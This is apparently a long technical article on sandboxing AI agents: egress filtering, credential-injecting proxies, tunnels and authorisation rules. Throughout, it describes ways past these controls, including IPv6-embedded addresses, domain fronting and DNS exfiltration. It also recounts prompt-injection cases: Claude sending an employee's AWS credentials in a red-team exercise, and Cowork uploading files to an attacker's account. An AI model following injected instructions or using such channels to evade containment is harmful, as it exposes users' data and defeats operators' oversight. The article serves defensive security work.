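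Some IPv6 formats contain an IPv4 address. Examples are IPv4-mapped addresses, such as ::ffff:10.0.12.7, and the addresses used by NAT64, which lets IPv6-only networks reach IPv4 servers through a gateway that extracts the IPv4 address and connects to it. A filter that compares the whole address only with IPv6 ranges may miss a private IPv4 address inside it and treat the destination as public. Box extracts the IPv4 address from both formats before testing it.

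Miggo's *CVE-2026-53754* describes this mistake in the server of a web-crawling tool. The server's block list missed several IPv6 forms that contain IPv4 addresses, as well as the IPv6 unspecified address (all zeros). An attacker could use these addresses to reach internal services and cloud metadata, and the server didn't require a login by default.

An operator can also avoid the problem by not using IPv6, if the tasks don't need it. Sail Research, a sandbox vendor, rejects IPv6 entries in its allowlists because its sandboxes don't reach the internet over IPv6.

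### Docker's exception for permitted names

In early 2026, Docker's sandbox proxy skipped the address check (step 3) for explicitly allowed hosts, which Docker wrote was "for performance". The default policy allowed all subdomains of anthropic.com, so an attacker relying on the defaults would have needed control of one of Anthropic's DNS records, which is unlikely. The risk would have been much greater for a user who allowed every subdomain of a hosting provider that let customers choose where their subdomains pointed.

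The exception had its greatest effect under the stricter policy that Docker suggested for production, which refused every host without an allow rule. Every request that got through had matched an allow rule, so by Docker's account the proxy skipped the address check for all of them. But the section on matching in the same documentation stated that the proxy checks the addresses of allowed domains against the blocked ranges. The two statements contradict each other, and an operator would have had to test the software to find out which was right.

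Docker replaced the old commands with a separate tool, sbx, which may still have the weakness. Docker's *Policy concepts*, which covers sbx, describes no such exception, but it doesn't specify whether the proxy checks a permitted name's resolved address against the address-range rules. If the proxy checks only the name, a rule blocking 10.0.0.0/8 won't stop a connection to a permitted name that resolves to 10.0.12.7.

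Docker's description of its presets doesn't settle whether an allowed name can lead to a private address, because it mentions no built-in deny rule for private ranges. An operator can test this by denying 10.0.0.0/8, allowing a name that points to a harmless internal server in that range, and trying to connect from the sandbox. Until then, it is safer to assume that the connection would succeed.

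### What domain rules miss

Many websites can share one address. Load balancers and content delivery networks use the name in each request to choose which site to serve. A firewall that converts permitted names into permitted addresses can't distinguish between sites that share an address.

Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* finds this weakness in an example firewall that Anthropic published for Claude Code. A start-up script looks up each permitted host and adds its addresses to the firewall. If an address belongs to an AWS load balancer, the sandbox can also request other sites behind that load balancer. The firewall also allows connections to any address on port 22, the SSH port, so a program can bypass the list of hosts. Formal sells a proxy that inspects requests, but its criticism follows directly from the firewall's rules.

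Blocking a hostname is also harder when it shares an address with an allowed one. Docker (2026) added help text about the limits of such blocking in version 0.54.0 of its sandbox tool, released on 16 November.

A filter can tell sites apart by reading the server name that the client sends at the start of a TLS connection. Vercel's domain rules for HTTPS work this way. Sail Research closes a connection to a listed hostname unless it begins with a plain HTTP request or a TLS handshake that includes the server name, so SSH and database connections need an address rule.

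But code in the sandbox chooses the server name it sends. If the filter forwards the connection to whatever address the code chose, the code can send a permitted name while connecting to an unrelated machine. The filter should instead look up the name itself and connect to the resulting address, as in steps 2 to 4.

The HTTP request inside the encrypted connection also contains the site's name, in its Host header. Some shared servers use this name to choose the site, so code can send a permitted name in the TLS handshake and then request a different site. This is called domain fronting. A server can reject requests in which the two names differ, but the sandbox's operator usually doesn't control the server.

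| What the filter compares | A different site at a permitted address | A permitted TLS name with a different HTTP host |
|---|---|---|
| Address only | Permits | Permits |
| TLS server name | Refuses | Permits |
| TLS server name and HTTP host | Refuses | Refuses |

To compare the HTTP host in HTTPS traffic, the proxy has to intercept TLS, and it has to check every request because one connection can carry several. Docker's current proxy checks each request separately when a rule specifies a method or path, and it blocks connections it would need to inspect but can't. For programs that use certificate pinning, Docker's earlier proxy had a bypass mode that passed traffic through without reading it. Docker warned that the proxy couldn't detect domain fronting in that mode.

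Box requires the TLS name to match the host that the client requested from the proxy. But it can't detect a different name in the Host header when it leaves the connection encrypted, as it does by default for hosts without a secret. Decrypting every connection would fix this but let the proxy read far more private data.

Encrypted Client Hello, a TLS extension, hides the real server name from the filter. The client encrypts that name and leaves a different one readable, typically the hosting provider's. Blaxel's *How to add outbound allow-listing and egress control to an agent sandbox* calls this a blind spot for filters that rely on the server name. Box refuses these connections, which may break some clients, but an agent that needs only a short list of known sites has little reason to hide their names from its own proxy.

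### DNS lookups as an outgoing channel

Rules that apply only to connections don't stop code from hiding data in the domain names it looks up. The data reaches the domain's DNS server even if the sandbox never connects to the address it gets back.

Docker's sandboxes had this gap in several releases. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, the sandbox's DNS server forwarded every lookup to the host without checking the network policy. Code could therefore send data to an attacker's domain even if the allowlist didn't include it. The entry rates the severity as medium (5.7 out of 10). Docker fixed the problem in version 0.33.0 by applying the policy to lookups.

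When a policy contains only addresses, Vercel leaves DNS lookups unrestricted, even if all the permitted ranges are private. A sandbox limited to 10.0.12.7/32 could still send data out through lookups, so Vercel recommends adding domain rules to restrict them. Sail Research takes the safer approach of permitting lookups only for names on the allowlist, so an allowlist containing only addresses permits none.

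Step 2 of the destination check is a DNS lookup, which can send data out even if the proxy then refuses the request. The proxy must therefore apply its policy on names before the lookup. Box can ask a person to approve a host that isn't on its allowlist, and it doesn't look up the name until that person has agreed. Code inside a Box sandbox can't make its own DNS queries because the virtual machine has no network card.

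### Pluto Security's test of Claude Managed Agents

Pluto Security (2026) tested Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted agents, from inside a sandbox in April 2026, when the product was in public beta. Its researchers set the environment to limited networking and permitted only api.github.com. The default setting allowed unrestricted internet access.

Connections to the metadata address, 169.254.169.254, and to addresses in the 10.x, 172.16.x and 192.168.x ranges timed out. The sandbox's settings excluded the metadata address from proxying, so the proxy couldn't have blocked connections to it. The researchers concluded that a packet filter outside the container was dropping the traffic.

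That is probably right, but a connection to an unused private address also times out. The metadata result is better evidence, because cloud machines normally have a service at that address. Pluto Security doesn't report tests of the carrier-grade NAT range or of private IPv6 addresses, so its results don't cover every range that a sandbox should block.

The researchers also tried to bypass the proxy. When they removed the proxy settings, name lookups failed because the container had no DNS server of its own. A direct connection to a public address, 8.8.8.8 on port 443, timed out. They couldn't use their own proxy because the sandbox couldn't look up that proxy's name. Requests for unlisted hosts through Anthropic's proxy returned a 403 error. These results are good evidence that ordinary web traffic had to go through Anthropic's proxy.

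The list of permitted hosts was longer than the one the researchers had set. The sandbox logged in to the proxy with a signed token that any program inside could read. The token listed api.github.com and six other hosts:

- api.anthropic.com
- api-staging.anthropic.com
- statsig.anthropic.com
- statsig.com
- sentry.io
- artifactory.infra.ant.dev

The configuration Anthropic's interface returned to the user didn't include these six hosts. Pluto Security thinks they are probably used for things like error reporting and feature flags, which turn product features on and off. An operator needs to know about them because code can misuse a permitted host. A hostile program could also read the token to learn which hosts to try.

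The proxy very likely permits the six hosts, since the token's list exists to control access, but the study doesn't confirm it. The researchers found the hosts by reading the token and describe no attempt to connect to them. The proxy didn't always behave as the token's fields suggested. One field indicated that the proxy wouldn't strictly tie the token to its container, but the proxy refused the token when the researchers used it from another container.

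Pluto Security disclosed its findings to Anthropic and says it received no reply. The study covers one beta product, and Anthropic may have changed the list since. The study doesn't test domain fronting. Anthropic's proxy decrypted the HTTPS traffic, so it could have compared the TLS name with the HTTP host, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

### The missing guard in Sandman

A correct rule has no effect until it is installed. *Sandman*, the October 2026 paper on Amazon's sandbox service for training agents, reports that all six pods in a live check could reach the internet despite labels marking them as having no internet access. In Kubernetes, a label is text attached to a pod and doesn't block traffic by itself. Sandman's pod-creation software added the label, but only a patched version also installed the guard, a set of packet rules that blocks outgoing traffic.

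The six were test pods that Amazon's engineers had created to check training tasks. Another 2,540 pods in the same namespace had both the label and the guard. The fault was therefore rare in that namespace, but an administrator couldn't have found the six exceptions from the labels alone.

The guard also blocks the metadata service. Pods without the guard could get the tokens that IMDSv2 requires, because the cluster let the reply cross two network hops. The engineers chose not to try to obtain credentials this way. They left the hop limit unchanged, so other workloads on the cluster without the guard remain exposed.

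A missing guard can also change training results. The engineers graded 500 reference solutions to programming tasks under different conditions, and 11 got a different verdict when outgoing traffic was blocked. So if a label is wrong, code can earn a different reward than the training team expects.

Sandman now installs the guard itself and won't apply the label without it. Set-up containers, which have permission to administer the network, install the packet rules before the agent's container starts. The outbound rules permit only loopback traffic and replies to incoming connections. The agent's code runs as root but can't change the rules. Before grading, a probe inside the pod checks whether outbound access matches the declared setting.

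In tests that created one sandbox at a time, the median creation time was 2.18 seconds without guards and 3.71 seconds with both the outbound guard and a separate inbound one. Together, the two guards added 1.53 seconds, or about 70%, but the paper gives no separate figure for the outbound guard.

The engineers also measured bursts of 10,000 sandboxes. One run with both guards took 315 seconds to make all of them usable, while three runs without guards took 237 to 282 seconds. The delay would matter little for an agent that spends several minutes on a ticket, but it matters more in training, where each grading may need a new sandbox.

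Controlled tests of TCP and DNS passed after the fix. When the engineers declared the wrong time limit and the wrong hash seed (a setting that affects program behaviour) on 240 pods, the probe caught every case, but they don't report testing it with a wrong network setting. They ran all their security checks on their own pods in one cluster, and they don't claim protection against a malicious neighbour. The six pods prove that the label could be wrong, but they are too few to estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

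Docker's sandbox software had a similar problem with its block on ICMP. According to a vulnerability notice on releasealert.dev, the software didn't reapply the block to networks that it rebuilt after Docker's background service restarted. A sandbox that survived the restart could then send ICMP traffic to any host, whatever its allowlist contained, even if a test before the restart had shown that the block worked.

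Checking the written policy wouldn't have revealed either fault. Docker's "sbx policy check" command, for example, reports whether the current policy would allow a connection, not whether the sandbox can make one. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* tells users to attempt the connection from the sandbox and then read the log.

For the ticket-fixing agent, the company could run a small test server at another private address, such as 10.0.12.8, and confirm that an ordinary machine on the network can reach it. From the sandbox, the ticket service at 10.0.12.7 should respond and the test server should be unreachable. The company knows the test server is running, so a timeout there is much better evidence of a block than a timeout at an address that may be unused. The company should repeat the test after every restart and upgrade, and include a lookup of a name that the policy forbids.

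## Whether hiding a credential prevents its misuse

Code cannot copy a secret that never enters its sandbox. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post from May 2026, makes this claim whether the cause of the theft is a user, an attacker, or a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal. The claim is correct for the secret itself, as long as no response brings the secret into the sandbox.

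The post also describes a test in which an agent gave away a credential it could read. In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee by email into running a prompt in Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step told Claude to read the employee's AWS credentials file and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's own defences had little to detect because the instruction came from the user. If the file had been inaccessible from the sandbox, Claude could not have sent the credentials.

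Hiding a credential also limits how long an attacker can use it. An attacker who copies a credential can use it from anywhere until someone revokes it. *SUDP* (2026), which proposes a protocol for delegating the use of secrets, calls this "durable authority compromise". If the credential is hidden, an attacker who steers the agent can use it only through the proxy and only while the agent is running.

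*Caging the Agents* acknowledges that an attacker who compromises an agent can still use the proxy's interface, though they don't get the keys. Kenney and colleagues scored eight threats before and after adding their company's vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each on a five-point scale. The score for sending a credential to the wrong site fell from 20 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the team's own judgements, but the smaller drop makes sense because a vault doesn't narrow a token's rights.

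### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to misuse its legitimate authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there, including the file of billing records. A user named that file for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it.

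The operating system allowed this because the compiler had the right to write there. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs needed more than two. Adding exceptions to the file rules didn't work well either, and the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

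Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and grant permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

A credential proxy can become a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. The sandbox names a destination, and the proxy adds authority that the sandbox doesn't have. The proxy can't distinguish a request for ticket 4128 that comes from the developer's task from one that comes from an instruction hidden in ticket 4127. The placeholder in the sandbox isn't a capability in Hardy's sense, because it identifies a token and not a ticket. *SUDP* is closer to his solution because it delegates a single authorised operation instead of the secret. A hijacked agent can therefore only propose operations, which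 still need authorisation.

Recent papers use the term for two different problems. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for cases where an agent is permitted to access a resource but its user is not. For example, an employee who can't open the salary database asks an agent that can. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses it for cases where injected text makes an agent serve an attacker's purpose: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

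These problems need different remedies. Limiting the agent to the employee's own rights solves the salary case, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection from making the agent do something the employee is allowed to do.

### One hidden token under three rules

Suppose the ticket service holds 5,000 tickets, and the proxy has a shared token that can read, edit and delete all of them. The developer's own account can read and edit the 200 tickets that belong to the developer's team, but can't delete any. Ticket 4127 is one of the 200, and it contains an instruction that the agent follows. What the agent can then do depends on the token and on the proxy's rule for using it:

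| Injected request | Shared token, any request to the host | Shared token, only GET /tickets/4127 | Developer's token, any request to the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 4127 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Read the team's other 199 tickets | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
| Read the remaining 4,800 tickets | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Edit the team's tickets | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
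| Delete tickets | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |

The whole-host rule may also let the agent get a credential of its own. Some services let an account create new access tokens through the same interface. If the ticket service does, the agent can request a new token and receive it inside the sandbox, where the attacker can copy it even though the original stays hidden. An operator who uses a whole-host rule should at least block the paths that create tokens, users and webhooks.

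The rule for one method and path is by far the tightest, but someone has to know the ticket number in advance. An agent that works through a hundred tickets overnight needs a hundred such rules or a pattern such as GET /tickets/*. The pattern works well with the developer's personal token because the agent can then read only 200 tickets and edit none, whereas with the shared token it could read all 5,000.

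An attacker also needs a way to get the data out, and the ticket service may provide one. The customer who wrote ticket 4127 can normally read the replies to it. If the agent can read other customers' tickets and reply to ticket 4127, it can put those customers' data in its reply without contacting any other host.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, argues that checking each action separately can't prevent this kind of leak, because every action in it is permitted. Muruaga's system records what an agent has done in a session and refuses prohibited combinations, such as reading confidential documents and then sending external messages. The operator has to define the types of action carefully, because a rule against reading a ticket and then replying would stop all support work. Limiting the rule to reading another customer's ticket and then replying would stop the leak, but it would also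 block an agent from looking up how a colleague solved a similar ticket before replying, which is a normal part of the job.

### Files sent to someone else's account

Anthropic's Cowork, a desktop agent for office work, had a related weakness. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, reported on 14 January that the security firm Prompt Armor had found a way to get files out through a domain that Cowork permitted. Anthropic's May post explains how the attack worked. Cowork runs commands in a virtual machine that can contact only listed domains, and the list must include Anthropic's own API for the product to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used that key to upload other files from the folder to the attacker's Anthropic account.

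Cowork was designed to keep the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain, outside the virtual machine. Hiding them didn't help, because the upload used the attacker's credentials. The proxy checked only the destination, which was on the list of allowed destinations.

Anthropic fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts requests to its API only if they carry the session token issued to the agent's virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content. It runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. Because it runs there, the check works only if the agent's code lacks the privileges to remove it.

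Allowing a host can let an agent send data to accounts the company has not approved. Anthropic now treats an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function available at that domain. The same applies to email, chat, and the code hosts and cloud storage that broad allowlists permit, so rules for these services have to identify the account as well as the host. The proxy can require the company's own credential or permit only paths that belong to the company's account.

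A credential proxy that overwrites whatever key the client sends would have accidentally protected the files, because replacing the attacker's key would have sent them to the user's own account. A proxy that only replaces a placeholder would have let the attacker's key through. Overwriting is safer here, but it fails if the service also accepts a key somewhere the proxy doesn't overwrite.

### Rules about the request

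Request-level rules restrict what the agent can do at a permitted host. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for sandboxing agents, blocks every destination without a rule, and each rule can specify the host, port, HTTP method, path and calling program, according to NVIDIA's *How do I stop an autonomous AI agent from making arbitrary outbound* (2026). However, the proxy has to decrypt HTTPS traffic to enforce request-level rules, and someone has to learn each service's interface and update the rules when it changes.

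Tying a rule to the calling program helps against a malicious package that makes its own requests, but does little against a steered agent, which can run the permitted ticket client with different arguments. Like OpenShell, NemoClaw identifies programs by their hashes, so the operator has to update the rule whenever the client changes.

Rules based on HTTP methods and paths are sometimes too coarse. MCP servers reached over HTTP usually receive every tool call as a POST to the same path, so a useful rule has to be based on the tool's name and arguments in the body. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examines three public toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none checks whether the values in a particular call are authorised before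 running it. For example, if an agent has a refund tool, a correctly formatted refund to an attacker's account goes through unless the developer has added a check.

Mellafe Zuvic built such a check, ScopeGate, and sent the same payout request through LangChain with and without it. Without the check, LangChain changed the payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the request because that account wasn't on the operator's list. The list has to come from outside the model, since an injection that can change the request could also change a list the model had written. The value checks also need testing. An early version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that the comparison with the limit failed to catch.

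*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference a tool call's arguments make, using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel and banking tasks with planted prompt injections. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing order for rent, transaction 7, to 1,200. The notice also contains a planted instruction to redirect transaction 6 to an attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so a rule that checks only the tool's name has to allow both or refuse both.

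Sharma and colleagues tested each defence by presenting it with calls that the task didn't need and recording whether it would have allowed them, without waiting for an agent to attempt the attacks. An allowlist of tool names permitted 99 of 609 attacks, while a list that also fixed the exact arguments permitted one. They wrote the exact list from the benchmark's own answers, which no operator has in advance, so it is a limit to aim for rather than a list operators could deploy. Even this list allowed every required call in only 71 of 92 tasks.

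Four existing defences fell in between, permitting 16 to 46 of the 609 attacks in their standard configurations. They differed far more in how much they disrupted ordinary work. *Progent* (2025), which generates an allowlist for each task and updates it as results arrive, completed as many tasks as an undefended agent when the stronger of two models wrote its rules. AC4A, which sets its rules once per task, had a completion rate 35.1 percentage points lower. Both allowed nearly the same amount of unnecessary access. Strict rules therefore don't have to block useful work, but rules that fit the task badly can block a lot of it and still allow unnecessary access.

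### The requesting user's rights

With per-user identity, the agent acts with the rights of the person who asked. Podala Narasimha recommends OAuth token exchange, in which a gateway exchanges the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent. The service then permits only operations allowed to both. An agent limited to reading can read the developer's 200 tickets but can't change them.

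In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested how much verifying the user's identity adds to rules about a tool call's arguments. In the full system, the user's software signs every message, and a gateway outside the agent's machine checks the signature before allowing a tool call on that user's behalf. Of nine cases from a published study of agent failures, the full system blocked all nine, argument rules alone blocked four, and tokens that recorded only who had delegated the work blocked none. Kodathala reimplemented the two simpler designs, so the test compares components rather than the original products.

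In the five cases that argument rules missed, someone other than the owner asked for something the owner could legitimately do. Kodathala acknowledges that checking identity doesn't help when an injected instruction runs under the user's own authority. The instruction in ticket 4127 does this if it asks for one of the team's other 199 tickets.

A second test by Kodathala shows the limit. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the injection and the user share one identity, so the gateway relied on a list of known payees. It blocked seven calls that the agents directed at the attacker. It also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. Without the gateway, no attack had succeeded against either model, so on this test the list reduced usefulness with no measured gain in security.

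Identity is also harder to manage when no user is present. Kodathala's gateway accepts a tool call only within a limited time after a signed message from a user. An agent that works through tickets overnight would need a longer time limit or its own identity, which would again raise the question of how much access it should have. Anthropic has not settled whether agents in general should have separate identities or inherit the user's permissions. For Cowork, it gives each virtual machine a limited token that it can revoke without revoking the user's own token.

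Per-user rights also require internal services to identify the caller, which is why Anthropic recommends a login on every MCP server behind its tunnels. Adding logins is a lot of work for a company with dozens of old internal tools, since each one needs a sign-in page and correct permissions. It is worthwhile even though a manipulated agent can use a valid login, because without one the agent's access isn't tied to the user's.

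### Narrower tools and redacted responses

An internal tool can give an agent far more access than the network rules appear to allow. Suppose the ticket MCP server offers a tool called "run query" that accepts any database command. The tunnel restricts the agent to one server and one port, but the agent can still read or change everything in the database that the server's account can. The "get ticket" tool exposes much less. Anthropic advises companies to give each MCP server only the tools and data that its purpose requires. But engineers then have to build a new tool whenever the agent needs something new, so they may be tempted to offer the general query tool instead.

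*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides the problem into several decisions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which arguments the tool accepts, how much of the output the model receives, and what a sub-agent inherits. Most of the rules above concern the tools and their arguments, and companies can easily overlook the output.

Making a tool read-only prevents edits and deletions, and it interferes little with tasks that only need information. According to Anthropic, an agent with read-only access to a database can be deployed far more broadly than one that writes to it. Progent's policies for AgentDojo allow non-sensitive read-only tools in every task because agents need them for planning. The restriction to non-sensitive tools matters because a read-only agent can still leak what it reads through any channel that lets it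 send text.

Response redaction removes sensitive parts of a reply before the model or the sandbox receives them, so a steered agent can't leak them. An agent that is fixing a bug needs the description and the error log, but probably not the customer's phone number, so the ticket tool can leave that field out. Redaction works well for separate fields but much less well for free text, where a filter has to recognise, for example, a password that a customer has pasted into a paragraph. Redaction can also remove something the agent needs, such as an email address that triggers the bug.

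Replies can also contain new credentials. Many services return attachments as signed links, which anyone who has them can open until they expire. Kenney and colleagues recommend removing signed links from logs, along with cookies and authorization headers. Also removing the links from the replies the agent receives would be safer, but the ticket tool would then have to fetch each attachment itself and return the contents.

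### Human approval

A person can catch a harmful request that no rule anticipated, such as a reply to one customer that includes another customer's data. But Anthropic reports that Claude Code users paid less attention to each permission prompt as the number of prompts grew. Users accepted about 93% of the prompts, though most of the requests were probably harmless, so this figure doesn't measure how often users made mistakes.

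The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic added a sandbox that lets Claude Code work freely inside the user's project folder but denies network access by default, which cut approval prompts by 84%. It later added auto mode, in which a classifier approves the safer actions. Anthropic estimates that auto mode blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. When Sharma and colleagues tested auto mode, it would have permitted 74 of the 581 attacks they could score. Auto mode seems a reasonable way to reduce interruptions inside a sandbox, but it misses too many attacks to be the only protection for customer data.

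Muruaga points out that an instruction such as "always ask before deleting" is only text in a prompt, which the model can ignore. The proxy or gateway should therefore hold the request until a person approves it. That person should see the actual recipient and text, because a steered agent can write a misleading summary. Even then, the employee who pasted the malicious prompt in Anthropic's exercise might well have approved the step that sent the credentials, because they had just been told it was routine.

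Kenney and colleagues recommend requiring approval for a short list of actions: transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to permissions, bulk exports, changes to production systems and expensive calls. For the ticket agent, the list might contain only replies to customers. The agent could draft a hundred replies overnight, and the developer could read them in the morning before the proxy sends any. This delays the replies by a few hours, which most support teams could accept for bug reports but not for an outage.

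### What the experiments measure

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how often agents misuse their access and how well various rules stop them, but none isolates the effect of hiding the credential. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with 122 working tools for tasks such as managing cloud systems, databases and email, and injected malicious requests. The attacks succeeded in 84.80% of cases on average. They succeeded more often against agents that chose each step as they went (90.55%) than against agents that planned the whole task first (79.05%). The study tested no defences, so it provides only a baseline.

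That baseline depends heavily on the model and the attack. Anthropic reports that on another benchmark, single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, and the rate rose to 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. These rates differ too much for an operator to use either as an estimate for its own agent.

Muruaga's evaluation removes this uncertainty by assuming that the attack has already fooled the model. It inserts the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one and records whether the authorisation system blocks it:

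| Outcome of the inserted attack | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaves, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destructive action | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The last two rows show the effect of comparing each action with a purpose that the user declared at the start. The zero in the first row only confirms that the software applies its rules, because a system that prohibits reading confidential data and then sending it out should block an attack that does exactly that. It doesn't show whether an operator would have written the right rules. The drop in task completion is more informative. Across 949 pairs of tasks and injections, the completion rate was 8.6 percentage points lower in one setting and 13.9 points lower in the other.

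These results are good evidence that limits on actions reduce misuse, but they come mostly from simulated tools, and none come from tests of method and path rules at a credential-injecting proxy. Kenney and colleagues tested a real vault, but not with an agent under attack. They say the most valuable next step is to run a prompt-injection benchmark behind the vault.

A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks and attacks in four configurations, with the token visible or hidden and the rules broad or narrow. It would count copied tokens separately from harmful requests. Under broad rules, hiding the token should nearly eliminate copied tokens but leave the number of harmful requests almost unchanged, though nobody has published this measurement. The test should also record the drawbacks that *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists for any such mechanism,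 including wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users.

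## What happens when the proxy or relay fails

A company that keeps the ticket token out of the sandbox has to store it somewhere else, such as in a proxy. If the proxy also adds tokens for the wiki, the code host and a cloud account, an intruder who takes it over gets all of them. A tunnel concentrates network access in a similar way, because the program at its inner end accepts requests from outside and can connect to internal services. A critic could therefore object that both designs only gather the risk from many sandboxes into one component. How serious this is depends on what an intruder would find there and how easily the component fails.

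### What each component holds

For the ticket service, the main components hold roughly the following:

| Component | Credentials | Requests it can read | Routes into the private network | What it can log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packet filter on the host | None | Only unencrypted ones | The exceptions it permits, such as 10.0.12.7:443 | Addresses, ports and times |
| Credential-injecting proxy | The real token for each service, and usually a key for signing certificates | All requests to the hosts it decrypts | Whatever its machine can reach | Full requests to those hosts |
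| cloudflared, the connector in Anthropic's tunnel | The tunnel token | None, because of the inner TLS | The tunnel's proxy | Connections and errors |
| The proxy in Anthropic's tunnel | A TLS private key | Every tool call and reply, with the user's token | Every address in allowed_ips | Calls and refused destinations |
| OpenAI's tunnel-client | An OpenAI API key | Every tool call and reply | The MCP servers and Harpoon targets in its settings | Its own health and traffic |
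| Ticket MCP server | A login for the ticket service | Calls to its own tools | The ticket service | Each call, with the user's name if it requires a login |

The credential-injecting proxy is the most damaging component for an intruder to compromise, because it holds long-lived keys, handles traffic in readable form, and can reach the services that accept those keys. A packet filter holds almost nothing worth stealing, but an intruder who controls it can open new routes.

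Some of the limits in the table apply only while the component that enforces them is working properly. The proxy in Anthropic's tunnel enforces allowed_ips itself, so an intruder who takes over the proxy can ignore the list. Anthropic therefore advises companies to restrict the proxy and cloudflared with separate firewall rules. If the firewall lets the proxy's machine reach only 10.0.12.7:9000, an intruder who controls the proxy still can't scan the rest of the network.

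### Stolen tunnel keys

The most important secrets in Anthropic's tunnel are the tunnel token and the TLS private keys. Anthropic warns that an attacker with the token and one of the keys could impersonate the company's proxy and read the requests sent to its MCP servers. The warning doesn't cover the theft of only the token or only a key, but the likely result can be inferred from the tunnel's layers of encryption.

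An attacker who had only the token could probably connect to Cloudflare as the company's connector and receive some of its traffic. But Anthropic's back end sends a request only after the other end has presented a certificate from the company's certificate authority. The attacker has no such certificate, so the connection fails. They might disrupt the ticket tool and learn when agents call it, but they couldn't read the calls.

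An attacker with only a private key could pass the certificate check but would have no traffic to read, because Cloudflare delivers calls only to a connector with the token. The key would help someone who could already intercept the traffic, for example on the machine that runs cloudflared. A stolen server key would be useful until its certificate expires, and Anthropic says that certificate is valid for 90 days. A stolen key from the company's certificate authority would be useful for longer, because the attacker could sign new certificates with it.

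An attacker with both could read each tool call, including the user's OAuth token and any reply the agent was trying to post to a customer. They could also send back a fake ticket with instructions for the agent. They still wouldn't have a route to 10.0.12.7, since only the real proxy is inside the company's network.

Needing two secrets is good protection only if a thief has to steal them separately. Anthropic's recommended automatic set-up stores them together. Anthropic's instructions for removing a tunnel show that Docker Compose installations keep the private keys and the token in one folder, and Kubernetes installations keep the tunnel's credentials in a single Secret, the Kubernetes object for sensitive data. With manual set-up on Kubernetes, the operator creates one Secret for the token and another for the certificate, and can give different people access to each.

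An attacker with enough access to the company's Anthropic account may not need to steal either secret. According to Anthropic, the tunnel API can reveal the token and register a new certificate authority. An attacker who did both could then sign a certificate with their own authority. The accounts that administer a tunnel therefore need as much protection as the machine that runs it, and Anthropic recommends single sign-on for them.

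Anthropic tells companies that suspect a theft to stop the tunnel's programs, remove its MCP servers from agents' sessions and archive the tunnel, which invalidates the tunnel's token. They should then report the theft to Anthropic, create a new tunnel and replace any OAuth tokens that the affected MCP servers issued. Archiving the tunnel doesn't invalidate those OAuth tokens, so anyone who has copied one and can reach the MCP server another way can still use it.

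OpenAI says its client identifies itself with an API key, and that a company can also require a client certificate. If the key alone is enough, someone who stole it could presumably run a second client, collect calls from the queue and read them, since OpenAI describes no inner layer of encryption. The client certificate is therefore worth the extra work for a tunnel that carries customer data.

### Flaws in the software

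After two years of building sandboxes, Anthropic's general advice is to "be wary of custom components." Its hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), gVisor, and seccomp (a Linux filter on system calls) all held up, but its own allowlist proxy failed when it let Cowork upload files to an attacker's account. Anthropic's explanation is that standard tools have survived far more attacks than anything a company builds itself.

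The Cowork case only partly supports this lesson, because the proxy applied its rule correctly and a mature proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through. Anthropic's other example fits better. Three flaws reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 let a project's files trigger code before the user had agreed to trust the project. All three were in code that Anthropic had written.

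Published advisories show what can go wrong in proxies and sandboxes more generally:

| Software | Affected versions | Possible consequence | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| sandbox-runtime (Anthropic) | Before 0.0.16 | Sandboxed code makes requests that the policy should block | 0.0.16 |
| OpenShell (NVIDIA) | Up to 0.0.33 | An attacker gets around rules on requests and reads or changes data | No version listed |
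| OpenClaw, an open-source agent | Before 2026.6.6 | Less trusted callers reach internal destinations that the policy blocks | 2026.6.6 |
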